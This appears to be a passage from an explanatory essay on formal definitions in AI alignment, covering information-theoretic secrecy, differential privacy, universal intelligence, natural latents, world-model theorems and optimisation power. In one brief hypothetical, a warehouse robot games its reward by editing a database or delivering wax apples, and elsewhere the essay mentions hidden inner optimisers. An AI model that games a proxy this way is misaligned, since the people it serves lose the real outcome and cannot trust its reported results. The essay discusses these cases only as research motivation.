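Three pairs can occur, each with probability 1/3. If the two values were independent, the pair (0, 0) would have probability 1/9, so it occurs three times as often as it would under independence and contributes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The other two pairs would each have probability 2/9, so they occur one and a half times as often and contribute 0.585 bits each. The average of the three contributions is 0.918 bits, out of the 1.585 bits that the adversary would need to know *X* for certain.

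An engineer who found this leak could add a second test, for correlation between *Y* and the square of *X*. The next adversary would try cubes, or combine several readings (Wentworth's adversary uses fourth-order statistics). Requiring zero mutual information rules out all these methods at once. It makes *X* and *Y* independent, so every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from *Y* alone can contain more information about *X* than *Y* does, so if *Y* contains none, an adversary can't extract any, even with a faster computer or a cleverer method.

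### Can anyone build a device with zero leakage?

One of Wentworth's readers objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. Two fair coins, each flipped three times, may both come up heads, heads, tails. Estimating the mutual information from these flips gives 0.918 bits, the same as for the leaking device, even though the coins are independent. More flips would bring the estimate down, but no finite number would show that the true value is exactly zero. The reader added that the true value is never exactly zero in a physical device, because gravity alone makes any two objects within reach of each other very slightly correlated.

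Wentworth gave the 2ε argument in reply and also compared the measurement problem with the halting problem. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Programmers still write software that avoids infinite loops, because they only have to understand the program they are writing. Similarly, an engineer only needs a device simple enough to analyse, not a method that works for every device. The reader answered that programmers can read their code, whereas engineers only have samples from nature. Another commenter thought hardware falls somewhere in between, because engineers know a lot about how their devices work and can use a thick enough lead wall to bring a leak within a stated tolerance.

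The mathematics of information makes such a tolerance useful. If the leaked signal reaches the adversary with power *S*, mixed with independent Gaussian noise of power *N*, each reading reveals at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right) \text{ bits}$$

Suppose shielding reduces the signal to a millionth of the noise. Each reading then reveals at most 0.00000072 bits, so an adversary needs at least 355 million readings to learn a 256-bit key. A receiver that takes a million readings a second could collect them in six minutes. The engineer can change the key every minute, or add enough shielding to cut the signal by another factor of a thousand, which increases the time needed to four days. The engineer couldn't work out such margins from correlation, because a small correlation doesn't limit what an adversary can learn by other methods.

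Near-zero mutual information is still a weaker guarantee than zero, because mutual information is an average. Suppose a faulty device broadcasts its entire 256-bit key in one session out of a million and otherwise leaks nothing. Its mutual information is about 0.00026 bits per session, and an engineer who looked only at that number might approve it. Average and worst-case error differ here too, which is why cryptographers often prefer to limit the worst case directly.

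### A secret split between two signals

Another commenter called Wentworth's claim that the adversary learns nothing "flat out wrong". Suppose the key is a random bit, the device's power use is another random bit, and the radio signal is the XOR of the two, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Key | Power use | Radio signal |
|---|---|---|
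| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an adversary hears a radio signal of 1, the second and third rows are both possible, so the key is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The radio signal has exactly zero mutual information with the key, and so does power use. But an adversary who both hears the radio signal and reads the electricity meter knows the key for certain.

The commenter is right that zero mutual information between the radio and the key doesn't make the key safe. But the definition can handle this case if the engineer applies it jointly to everything the adversary observes. The engineer mistakenly left out the electricity meter. The mutual information between the key and the pair of signals is one bit, which is the whole key.

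No definition can supply the list of signals an engineer needs to consider. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, a device may leak information through vibrations, or through magnetic coupling between parts that its designers treat as independent. Zero mutual information protects against every way of exploiting a signal, but only for the signals the engineer has considered. The same participant thought a true name could still help engineers find the signals they have missed. For example, an engineer who has just made an adding circuit faster for some inputs than others might ask whether the timing now reveals the inputs.

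He conceded that if true names are supposed to produce designs that withstand unlimited optimisation, this defence fails and the strategy is "kind of sunk". He still made the more modest claim that people need true names to reduce a messy situation to something they can argue about at all. Wentworth agreed, and added that a proof with stated assumptions rules out large classes of unknown dangers at once. If something does go wrong, one of the assumptions must be false, so people know where to look.

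### Perfect secrecy

The XOR trick that defeated the engineer also protects messages. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, uses it to explain the one-time pad. If *A* and *B* are random strings of bits and *C* = *A* XOR *B*, learning *C* alone reveals nothing about *A*. In the pad, *A* is the message (which need not be random), *B* is a random key of the same length, and *C* is the encrypted text that an enemy may intercept. The recipient XORs *C* with a copy of the key to recover the message.

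Claude Shannon gave a mathematical theory of such systems in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Lecture notes from Boston University state his condition of perfect secrecy as follows, for every message *m*, every encrypted text *c* and every probability distribution over messages:

$$\Pr[M = m \mid C = c] = \Pr[M = m]$$

An enemy who thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the message was an order to attack must still think so after intercepting the encrypted text. This is the same as requiring zero mutual information between the message and the encrypted text.

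The pad meets this condition because exactly one key turns any given message into any given encrypted text, and all the keys are equally likely. Every message is therefore equally likely to produce the text that the enemy intercepted, so the text is no evidence for any of them. University of Washington's *Shannon's Characterization of Perfect Secrecy* also gives the converse, that a system with equal numbers of keys, messages and encrypted texts is perfectly secret only if it has these two properties. Against the pad, an enemy with unlimited computing power could try every key on a six-letter message, but would get all 309 million six-letter strings, including ATTACK and DEFEND, and would have no reason to prefer any of them.

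People used the one-time pad long before they had this proof. *Frank Miller Inventor of the One Time Pad* traces the first known description to an 1882 telegraph codebook by Miller, a Californian banker. That was about 35 years before the work of Gilbert Vernam and Joseph Mauborgne, who are usually credited with the invention. Wentworth cites the pad as evidence that people can stumble on a true name, and claims that its security was intuitively obvious.

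It is debatable how obvious this was. Vernam's employer, AT&T, also developed a version that needed less key material because it combined two loops of tape. Loops of 1,000 and 999 characters give a combined key that runs for 999,000 characters before repeating. The American cryptanalyst William Friedman broke this version. Shannon's conditions make the flaw easy to see, since 1,999 random characters can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible 999,000-character keys. Without those conditions, capable engineers could not reliably tell the secure system from the insecure one.

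Even the one-time pad failed in practice when its users reused keys. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Early use of one time pad technique discovered* (2011) attributes the success of Venona, an American and British codebreaking project, to the Soviet Union's reuse of some pads. If two messages share a key, XORing the encrypted texts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, from which a codebreaker can often recover both. Shannon's theorem still holds, because it assumes a fresh key for each message.

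Perfect secrecy also doesn't prevent tampering. An enemy who knows that the first digit of a payment order is a 1 can turn it into a 9 by flipping one bit of the encrypted text, without learning anything about the rest. Cryptographers needed a separate definition, and separate methods, to prevent this.

### Differential privacy

Data privacy offers a comparison that Wentworth doesn't make himself. Hospitals and statistical offices want to publish useful data without exposing the people in it. Even with names removed, a date of birth, sex and postcode together often identify someone. An early remedy, k-anonymity, required every combination of such details in a published table to belong to at least *k* people. In a 5-anonymous table, a neighbour who knows your details can only narrow your record down to a group of five or more.

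Attackers found ways round this. If everyone in your group has cancer, your neighbour learns that you do too, without knowing which record is yours. Or suppose that two hospitals you have been to each publish a 5-anonymous table. If cancer is the only diagnosis that appears in your group in both tables, your neighbour can work out that you have it, even though each table is safe by the definition. The radio signal and the electricity meter gave away the key in a similar way.

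In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a condition on the procedure that produces the published data instead of on the data themselves. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

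For ε = 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.105, so changing your record can raise the chance of a particular result from 10 per cent to at most about 11 per cent. Suppose an insurer already knows everyone else's record and thinks there is an even chance that yours shows cancer. After seeing the published result, the insurer can be at most 52.5 per cent sure, however much computing power it has. A hospital publishing its number of cancer patients can meet the condition by adding random noise, typically about 10 here, which hardly affects a count of 20,000.

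The values of ε for separate publications add up. After ten publications with ε = 0.1, the same insurer could be up to 73 per cent sure, and after a hundred the guarantee is almost worthless. Privacy still weakens with each publication, but publishers can calculate a limit on how fast this happens and treat ε as a budget. K-anonymity had no comparable rule for combining publications. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census.

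The known failures of differential privacy, like those of the one-time pad, come from how it is implemented rather than from the definition. The proof for a standard way of generating the noise assumed unlimited precision, but computers round numbers. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that, because of this rounding, the last few digits of the output could reveal the true answer.

Differential privacy is also narrower than the everyday concept. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, your insurer may raise your premium because you smoke. The definition allows this because the study would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without your record. You might still reasonably feel that the insurer has learned something private about you. One of Wentworth's commenters thought that people who search for the true name of a concept tend to find a precise definition of a slightly different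 concept, which deserves a new word.

### A measure of intelligence that depends on a choice of computer

Intelligence is closer to what agent foundations researchers study. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula step by step. They wanted a definition rather than a test. They argue that if people defined randomness by a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. This argument is close to Wentworth's reason for wanting true names.

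They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than one. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

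The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does the chess computer Deep Blue, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that records which actions have led to reward scores higher than both, and an agent that also plans a step ahead scores higher still. For example, it will climb a playground slide for no immediate reward so that it can slide down on the next turn. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is an idealised agent, impossible to run on a real computer, that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

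The trouble comes from *K*, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the same instructions may be longer in one programming language than in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If each of two machines can imitate the other using a 100-bit program, switching between them changes any complexity by at most 100 bits. That is trivial for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

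Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem was much worse. They take an AIXI built for one machine and imagine an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. They then choose a new universal machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9 per cent of the total weight. By the new measure, AIXI scores no more than 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however stupid it is.

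They also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like. The environment behind this result behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and punishes it forever if it acts. An AIXI that gives this environment half the weight will do nothing unless it already expects almost no reward. It never finds out that acting would go unpunished, because while it does nothing it sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary world.

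Such machines are hard to exclude as too contrived. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but by one measure they are close to ordinary machines. A machine that keeps AIXI idle whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs at most ten extra bits to run any ordinary program. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt was to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other, but it turned out that no stable ranking exists. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine leaves the choice of standard arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers averaging over machines, but averaging over all of them gives the same class of priors as before.

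The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. A predictor that uses the same simplicity weights makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that switching machines changes that number only by a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent has to take an action to get the evidence, so it may never see it. The constant can still matter for prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a guarantee for trained predictors keeps its form when the machine changes, but that its constants grow exponentially with the length of the translation.

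The choice of universal machine also affects present-day tests. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) scores language models against a small universal machine, and warns that a different machine could change most of the rankings. The programs in such a test are only tens of bits long, so even a short translation from one machine to another makes up a large part of the total length.

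### Why secrecy was easier to define than intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence depends on a choice of reference machine, and nothing in the idea of intelligence settles that choice. The successful definitions involve choices too. For instance, how many bits a leak reveals depends on how likely each secret was beforehand. But if a signal reveals nothing when every secret has some chance of occurring, it still reveals nothing when those chances change. Perfect secrecy has to hold for every distribution over messages, and differential privacy for every pair of databases that differ in one record. An opponent can't overturn either guarantee by starting from different assumptions, whereas a suitable choice of machine can put almost any agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking. The choice of machine doesn't affect which functions count as computable, though, since every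 universal machine can compute the same ones.

Removing the arbitrary choice doesn't guarantee a good definition, though. Leike and Hutter examine two other standards for AIXI that are exact and don't depend on the choice of machine, but neither matches what people mean by intelligence. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every agent meets this standard, including AIXI, because some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. The other standard requires an agent's average performance to approach the best possible in the long run, in every computable environment. An agent can meet it by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best possible performance is terrible. This standard also requires the agent to explore so much that it takes actions it knows are very likely to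 be disastrous.

Secrecy and privacy also have a natural limit, the attacker learning nothing, that doesn't depend on who is attacking. That advantage may be hard to reproduce. Intelligence, by contrast, is an ability, so a definition has to say which tasks count and how much each one counts. Definitions of agency and goals may well face the same difficulty, so mutual information is an encouraging example but not a very representative one.

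Wentworth's own test supports the same conclusion. Shannon's definition and differential privacy led to theorems that people could build on, such as the conditions on keys and the rule for adding up ε. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) doubts that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of Legg and Hutter's measure, because such a theorem would either depend on the particular choices in the formula or be so general that it said very little. The paper also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

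Anyone who proposes a formal definition of an agent can run a similar check before trying to prove much about it, by listing the choices in the formula, such as the prior, the machine or the way of dividing the world into parts, and changing them one at a time. If describing the same physical system differently makes a thermostat an agent, or stops a person from being one, the definition has the same weakness as Legg and Hutter's.

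## Why the search moves from human values to world models and abstraction

Wentworth wants true names both to specify what people want from an AI and to inspect trained systems for inner optimisers. For the first purpose, he would also accept a substitute for human values, such as corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. Yet he has spent years trying to formalise abstraction, which seems remote from both purposes. One reader of his 2022 post understood why "goal" needed a true name, but expected a search for human values to lead to something like metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. The reader asked where the other concepts came from.

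### Alice, Bob and the apple

Wentworth replied with an imaginary dialogue in which a philosopher asks an alignment researcher to suppose that Alice and Bob both want an apple. The philosopher never gets to the actual question because the researcher keeps interrupting to ask how to express the words mathematically.

The first difficulty is defining "want". The philosopher suggests a utility function, which the researcher finds dubious but roughly right. It means that, other things being equal, Alice accepts any trade that gets her the apple and refuses any that loses it. The philosopher objects that wanting isn't purely a matter of behaviour, but doesn't pursue the point.

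To write the example as a computer program, the researcher needs to know what inputs the utility functions take. In the standard theory, Alice maximises expected utility, and the inputs are random variables in her world model. One variable might represent whether the apple is in her bag. Alice assigns each possibility a probability and revises these probabilities when she looks in the bag.

She can use the rules of probability to revise the number, but they would work just as well if the variable stood for something else, or for nothing. Something else has to make the variable refer to the apple. Otherwise Alice might only want a certain pattern of signals from her eyes, which a good photograph could supply. The researcher doesn't know how to define an actual apple mathematically either, and the dialogue ends there.

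Another reader thought the researcher was being pedantic, because the philosopher's question probably had little to do with apples. This reader modelled the apple as an object with a single property, its owner. Alice's utility function returns one if the owner is Alice and zero otherwise, and Bob's does the same for Bob. The program then runs without any world models.

This shortcut is enough for deciding how two people should divide one apple. It is also enough for a chess program, because a position in the program's memory is all there is to the game. It isn't enough when a machine handles real apples. Suppose a warehouse robot maximises the number of apples that a database lists under Alice's name. The robot can raise that number by delivering apples to her, but also by delivering wax ones or editing the database. The "owner" property is now a proxy, which works only as long as something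 keeps the database accurate.

### The pointers problem

People infer most of what they care about rather than sensing it directly. For example, you see patches of green and brown and infer a tree. Statisticians call such an inferred quantity a latent variable. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's own world models, and that this makes it hard even to say what an AI should learn.

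Suppose an AI tries to learn your values by showing you pictures of possible worlds and asking you to rank them. One world has a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't show it, so you rank that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. Pictures of other worlds include news broadcasts showing mass graves, and you rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that you object to genocides only when the news covers them.

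Instead, the AI could describe its possible actions and ask you to rank them. But you can't predict all their effects, and your beliefs about the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into your world model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. The AI can't learn everything you value from your behaviour either. You may care whether people you will never meet are happy, but if nothing you do affects them, the AI can't infer this from your choices.

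These problems come from missing information, but Wentworth thinks there is a worse one. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that they are. Since there are no ghosts, an AI can't find out what would satisfy this value by learning more about the world. It also can't just adopt the person's world model, because that model may make bad predictions. If it uses a better model of its own, the things the person values may not appear in it. The difficulty remains even if we treat the person as an ideal reasoner with a utility function, so Wentworth thinks the problem lies in the pointers to what the person values, rather than in the values themselves.

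Trees are a more hopeful case than ghosts, because even an alien with a very different world model could notice that the same pattern occurs all over the Earth and that examining one tree gives information about others. If researchers could say mathematically which patterns any observer could find, they would know which human concepts an AI is likely to share. That would still not be a complete pointer. A commenter objected that finding out whether a concept corresponds to anything is a different problem from training an AI to pursue a concept it already has. The reply was that a real structure behind a concept only makes a pointer possible in principle.

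### Why abstraction

An abstraction leaves out most of a system's detail and keeps a summary that is useful for prediction. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Wentworth says that people care about things like trees and windows rather than fluctuations in quantum fields. If someone trying to learn human values knew which summaries to consider, they could therefore ignore nearly all conceivable utility functions.

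Abstraction also matters for inspecting a trained system. To find an inner optimiser, researchers have to say where in the system it begins and ends. Physics has no fundamental boundary between an agent and its environment, so Wentworth regards the agent as an abstraction.

He accepts that some concepts can be formalised without a theory of abstraction. Physicists did this for force and pressure, and he accepts that agency might be more like force than like "water bottle", which he doubts anyone could formalise this way. His argument for starting with abstraction is partly about speed, since Claude Shannon, whom he considers a once-in-fifty-years genius, took ten years to formalise a handful of concepts.

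Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, find the general argument plausible but question whether abstraction has to come first. They point out that people can do a lot of useful probability without measure theory, even though probability theory formally rests on it. They don't think this comparison refutes Wentworth, but it makes them cautious.

An abstraction can link people and machines only if both use it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones people use. As Chan, Lang and Jenner explain, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The mouse, like other animals, can ignore the movements of the cat's individual hairs because noise soon wipes out their effects.

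Wentworth's favourite evidence is how quickly children learn words. A black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, and a rule for recognising apples could classify each form either way. Each labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no other guidance would need 2¹⁰⁰ examples to find the right one. Children need only one or two, so they must already have some idea of what sort of thing a word is likely to stand for. This is good evidence that humans share abstractions, but weaker evidence that non-human minds share them too, because humans have similar brains.

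### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition for an abstraction that different minds can share. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two things that someone can observe, and Λ a latent variable in that person's model of them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two requirements. "Mediation" requires *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be independent once Λ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

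"Redundancy" requires that either observation alone be enough to determine Λ, at least approximately:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing *X*₁. It is zero if *X*₁ determines Λ exactly. Mediation can also be approximate. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in either half of the container gives the temperature of both, and once you know the temperature, observing the molecules' motions in one half gives you practically no information about those in the other.

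Suppose someone rolls a biased die a thousand times. *X*₁ is the first 500 rolls, *X*₂ is the last 500, and the latent is the die's bias. If we count only sixes and the chance of one is 30 per cent, each batch contains about 150, give or take ten. If you see 156 in the first batch and know nothing else about the die, you will expect far more in the second than the 83 or so that a fair die would give. Mediation here means that if you already know the chance is exactly 30 per cent, the first batch makes no difference and you expect 150. For redundancy, you can estimate the chance of a six from either batch, as 31 per cent if it contains 156 sixes or 29 per cent if it contains 143. You would learn very little from a single roll. Wentworth and Lorell add that their limits on the error get worse as the number of separate observations increases, so two long batches work much better than a thousand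 single rolls.

How well the bias meets both requirements depends on how precisely we state it. Estimates from the two batches of rolls will match only about one time in seven if we round them to the nearest whole per cent, but about 97 per cent of the time if we round to the nearest ten per cent. The coarser figure, however, leaves out something the batches have in common. If you know only that the chance of a six is between 25 and 35 per cent, with every value equally likely, and you see 170 sixes in the first batch, you should expect about 164 in the second. Coarser rounding therefore improves redundancy and worsens mediation. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias an approximate natural latent, but don't calculate the error for the die.

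Many useful latents fail the definition by a wide margin. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and each patient takes two tests that independently give the wrong result one time in ten. The disease explains why the results tend to match, so it satisfies mediation. But a single result still leaves about 0.47 of the original one bit of uncertainty about whether the patient is ill.

### What the theorem guarantees

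Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may use entirely different latents to explain them. Each observer's latents must satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because Bob could work out Alice's latent from his own. Anyone can work out hers from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, so the two observations share that information. They are independent once Bob knows his latent, so his latent must contain any information they share, including hers.

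The converse has a short proof. Bob is free to use *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are trivially independent once he knows *X*₁. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument it must also be a function of *X*₂, and these two conditions together are the redundancy requirement. In the clinic, Bob could treat the result of one test as basic and predict the other from it. He would make exactly the same predictions as Alice, but he could not work out for certain who was ill from any variable in his model.

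Small errors in the requirements lead only to small errors in the translation. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Carol flips it a thousand times and notes whether heads or tails has the majority, then does the same with another thousand flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

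If a human concept is a natural latent, then any AI that makes the same predictions about the two observations, and fully explains the connection between them, has enough information to reconstruct the concept. This would hold even if the AI's own concepts were very strange. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether their concepts will survive a change of theory, as Newton's concepts survive as approximations in general relativity.

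The guarantee would help with the pointers problem, but only where its assumptions hold. They fail when an AI is much better than people at predicting something, because its predictions then differ from theirs, and that is when people would most like to know what it is thinking. Natural latents also don't always exist. Two observations have an exact one only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and the observations are independent given its value. A stranger's happiness may be more like the disease than the die's bias, since other people often have only a few unreliable signs of it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the things people value correspond to natural latents.

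### Criticism of natural abstractions

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their critique two years before this paper, about Wentworth's earlier theorems on abstraction, but one of their objections applies equally to the new theorem. Information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to use. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and scrambling a message with one of them preserves all the information in it. An AI could therefore satisfy the theorem with a scrambled version of the human concept "happiness" that nobody could read in practice. Wentworth agreed and said this objection was his main focus at the time.

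They also objected that the definitions depend on how people divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are either both on the left of a box or both on the right. Their positions share one bit of information, which is the side they are on. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint gives the side, so these two variables need not share any information. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a similar weakness because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

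Wentworth thinks physics settles the choice, because things interact only with what is near them. It therefore makes sense to divide the world into local regions, but not to mix the states of five regions that are far apart. How someone describes each region internally doesn't affect the information it shares with others. One critic was only partly persuaded, because describing a large group of particles by their centre of mass is reasonable but not local in this sense. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve the disagreement, since it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what counts as *X*₁ and *X*₂.

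Some earlier theorems applied only in the limit of infinite distance, but most abstractions people care about can't be detected from very far away. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing next to the machine, but nobody in another galaxy could detect it. Wentworth conceded this as well. The 2025 paper improves on those theorems by bounding the error for finite sets of observations.

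Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that Wentworth called the natural abstraction hypothesis an empirical claim but had not run any major experiments. No theorem showed that learning systems would converge on the abstractions he defined. He had once called it "basically proven" that simple summaries exist for most physical systems, and he admitted in his reply that he had been overexcited. One of the three critics later wrote that they still stood by the criticisms, and that people seemed to discuss natural abstractions less than before. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

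### Do capable agents need world models?

Both the apple dialogue and the translation theorem assume that an agent has a world model, which isn't obvious. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. Developers have since trained many capable systems without building an explicit world model into them. The term is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

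*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, which gives the effects of interventions as well as correlations. Suppose a shop stocks either umbrellas or ice cream, and makes the same profit from umbrellas on a wet day as from ice cream on a dry one. It should stock umbrellas whenever the chance of rain is above one half. Now suppose the shop learns that someone will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the shop always makes the best choice and switches to umbrellas when *q* reaches 0.375, it must be treating the natural chance of rain as 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the probabilities in the environment and the direction of cause and effect.

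The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. The best decision has to depend on what the environment is like. The agent must also do well under every mixture of a large class of interventions, which can change any variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe. Under these assumptions, in almost all environments, an agent that always makes the best decision must have an exact causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best, the error in its model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

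Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions to achieve it. The number of steps in the goal is its depth. The agent counts as capable if its chance of achieving any goal of depth up to *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query its choices can estimate the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

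$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Imagine a robot with a lever that sometimes opens a door. You ask it to pull the lever a hundred times and to commit beforehand to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more often. If the robot switches from one to the other at around *k* = 30 as you vary *k*, you can infer from its choices, without looking inside it, that the lever works about 30 per cent of the time.

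The estimate improves as the agent becomes able to pursue longer goals. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at a depth of 50 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,000. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the probability is 0.01, the error at a depth of 50 is at most about 0.02, which is twice the true value. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no world model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that always acts optimally, whatever the probability of the transition being estimated.

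The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe it completely and get from any state to any other. The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on capability, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers environments that the agent can't observe completely, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents further theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

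These results come close to the kind of theorem Wentworth's acid test calls for. They are more convincing than the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that, under that theorem, an agent counts as having a model even if it does the same thing in every state.

The proofs concern information that someone could extract from an agent's choices, but they don't show that the agent uses it to plan. They also don't solve the problem of the apple. Richens and colleagues can recover how likely one state is to lead to another only because a researcher has already listed the states, and including "Alice has the apple" requires deciding what counts as an apple. The method also requires an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given, so it may not work on a system with an inner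 optimiser pursuing its own goal.

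## Optimisation

Anyone inspecting a trained AI for an inner optimiser needs to know what would count as one. Alex Altair writes in *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page for the research group Dovetail, that agent foundations has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people often feel they can recognise one. The main proposals differ on whether the defining feature is an unlikely result, a reliable return to the same result, or an internal search for that result.

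### Counting bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimisation by the size of the target that a process hits. The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a weight for each outcome. Add up the weights of all outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The optimisation power in bits is

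$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \left( \text{share of outcomes at least as good as } x \right)$$

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the process reaches the eighth best. The share of outcomes at least that good is 8/1,024, or 1/128, so the result counts as 7 bits. Reaching the fourth best would count as 8 bits.

The number of bits depends on the ordering. If we reverse the ranking, 1,017 of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as the same result, which now counts as about 0.01 bits. The number also depends on the weights. If the best eight outcomes together have half the total weight, reaching the eighth best counts as only one bit.

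*How to measure optimisation power* objects that people explain the measure in terms of the number of random tries a result would take, without defining a random try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) weights outcomes using a "default distribution", which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts. Seven bits of optimisation then means that the default probability of an outcome at least this good was one in 128.

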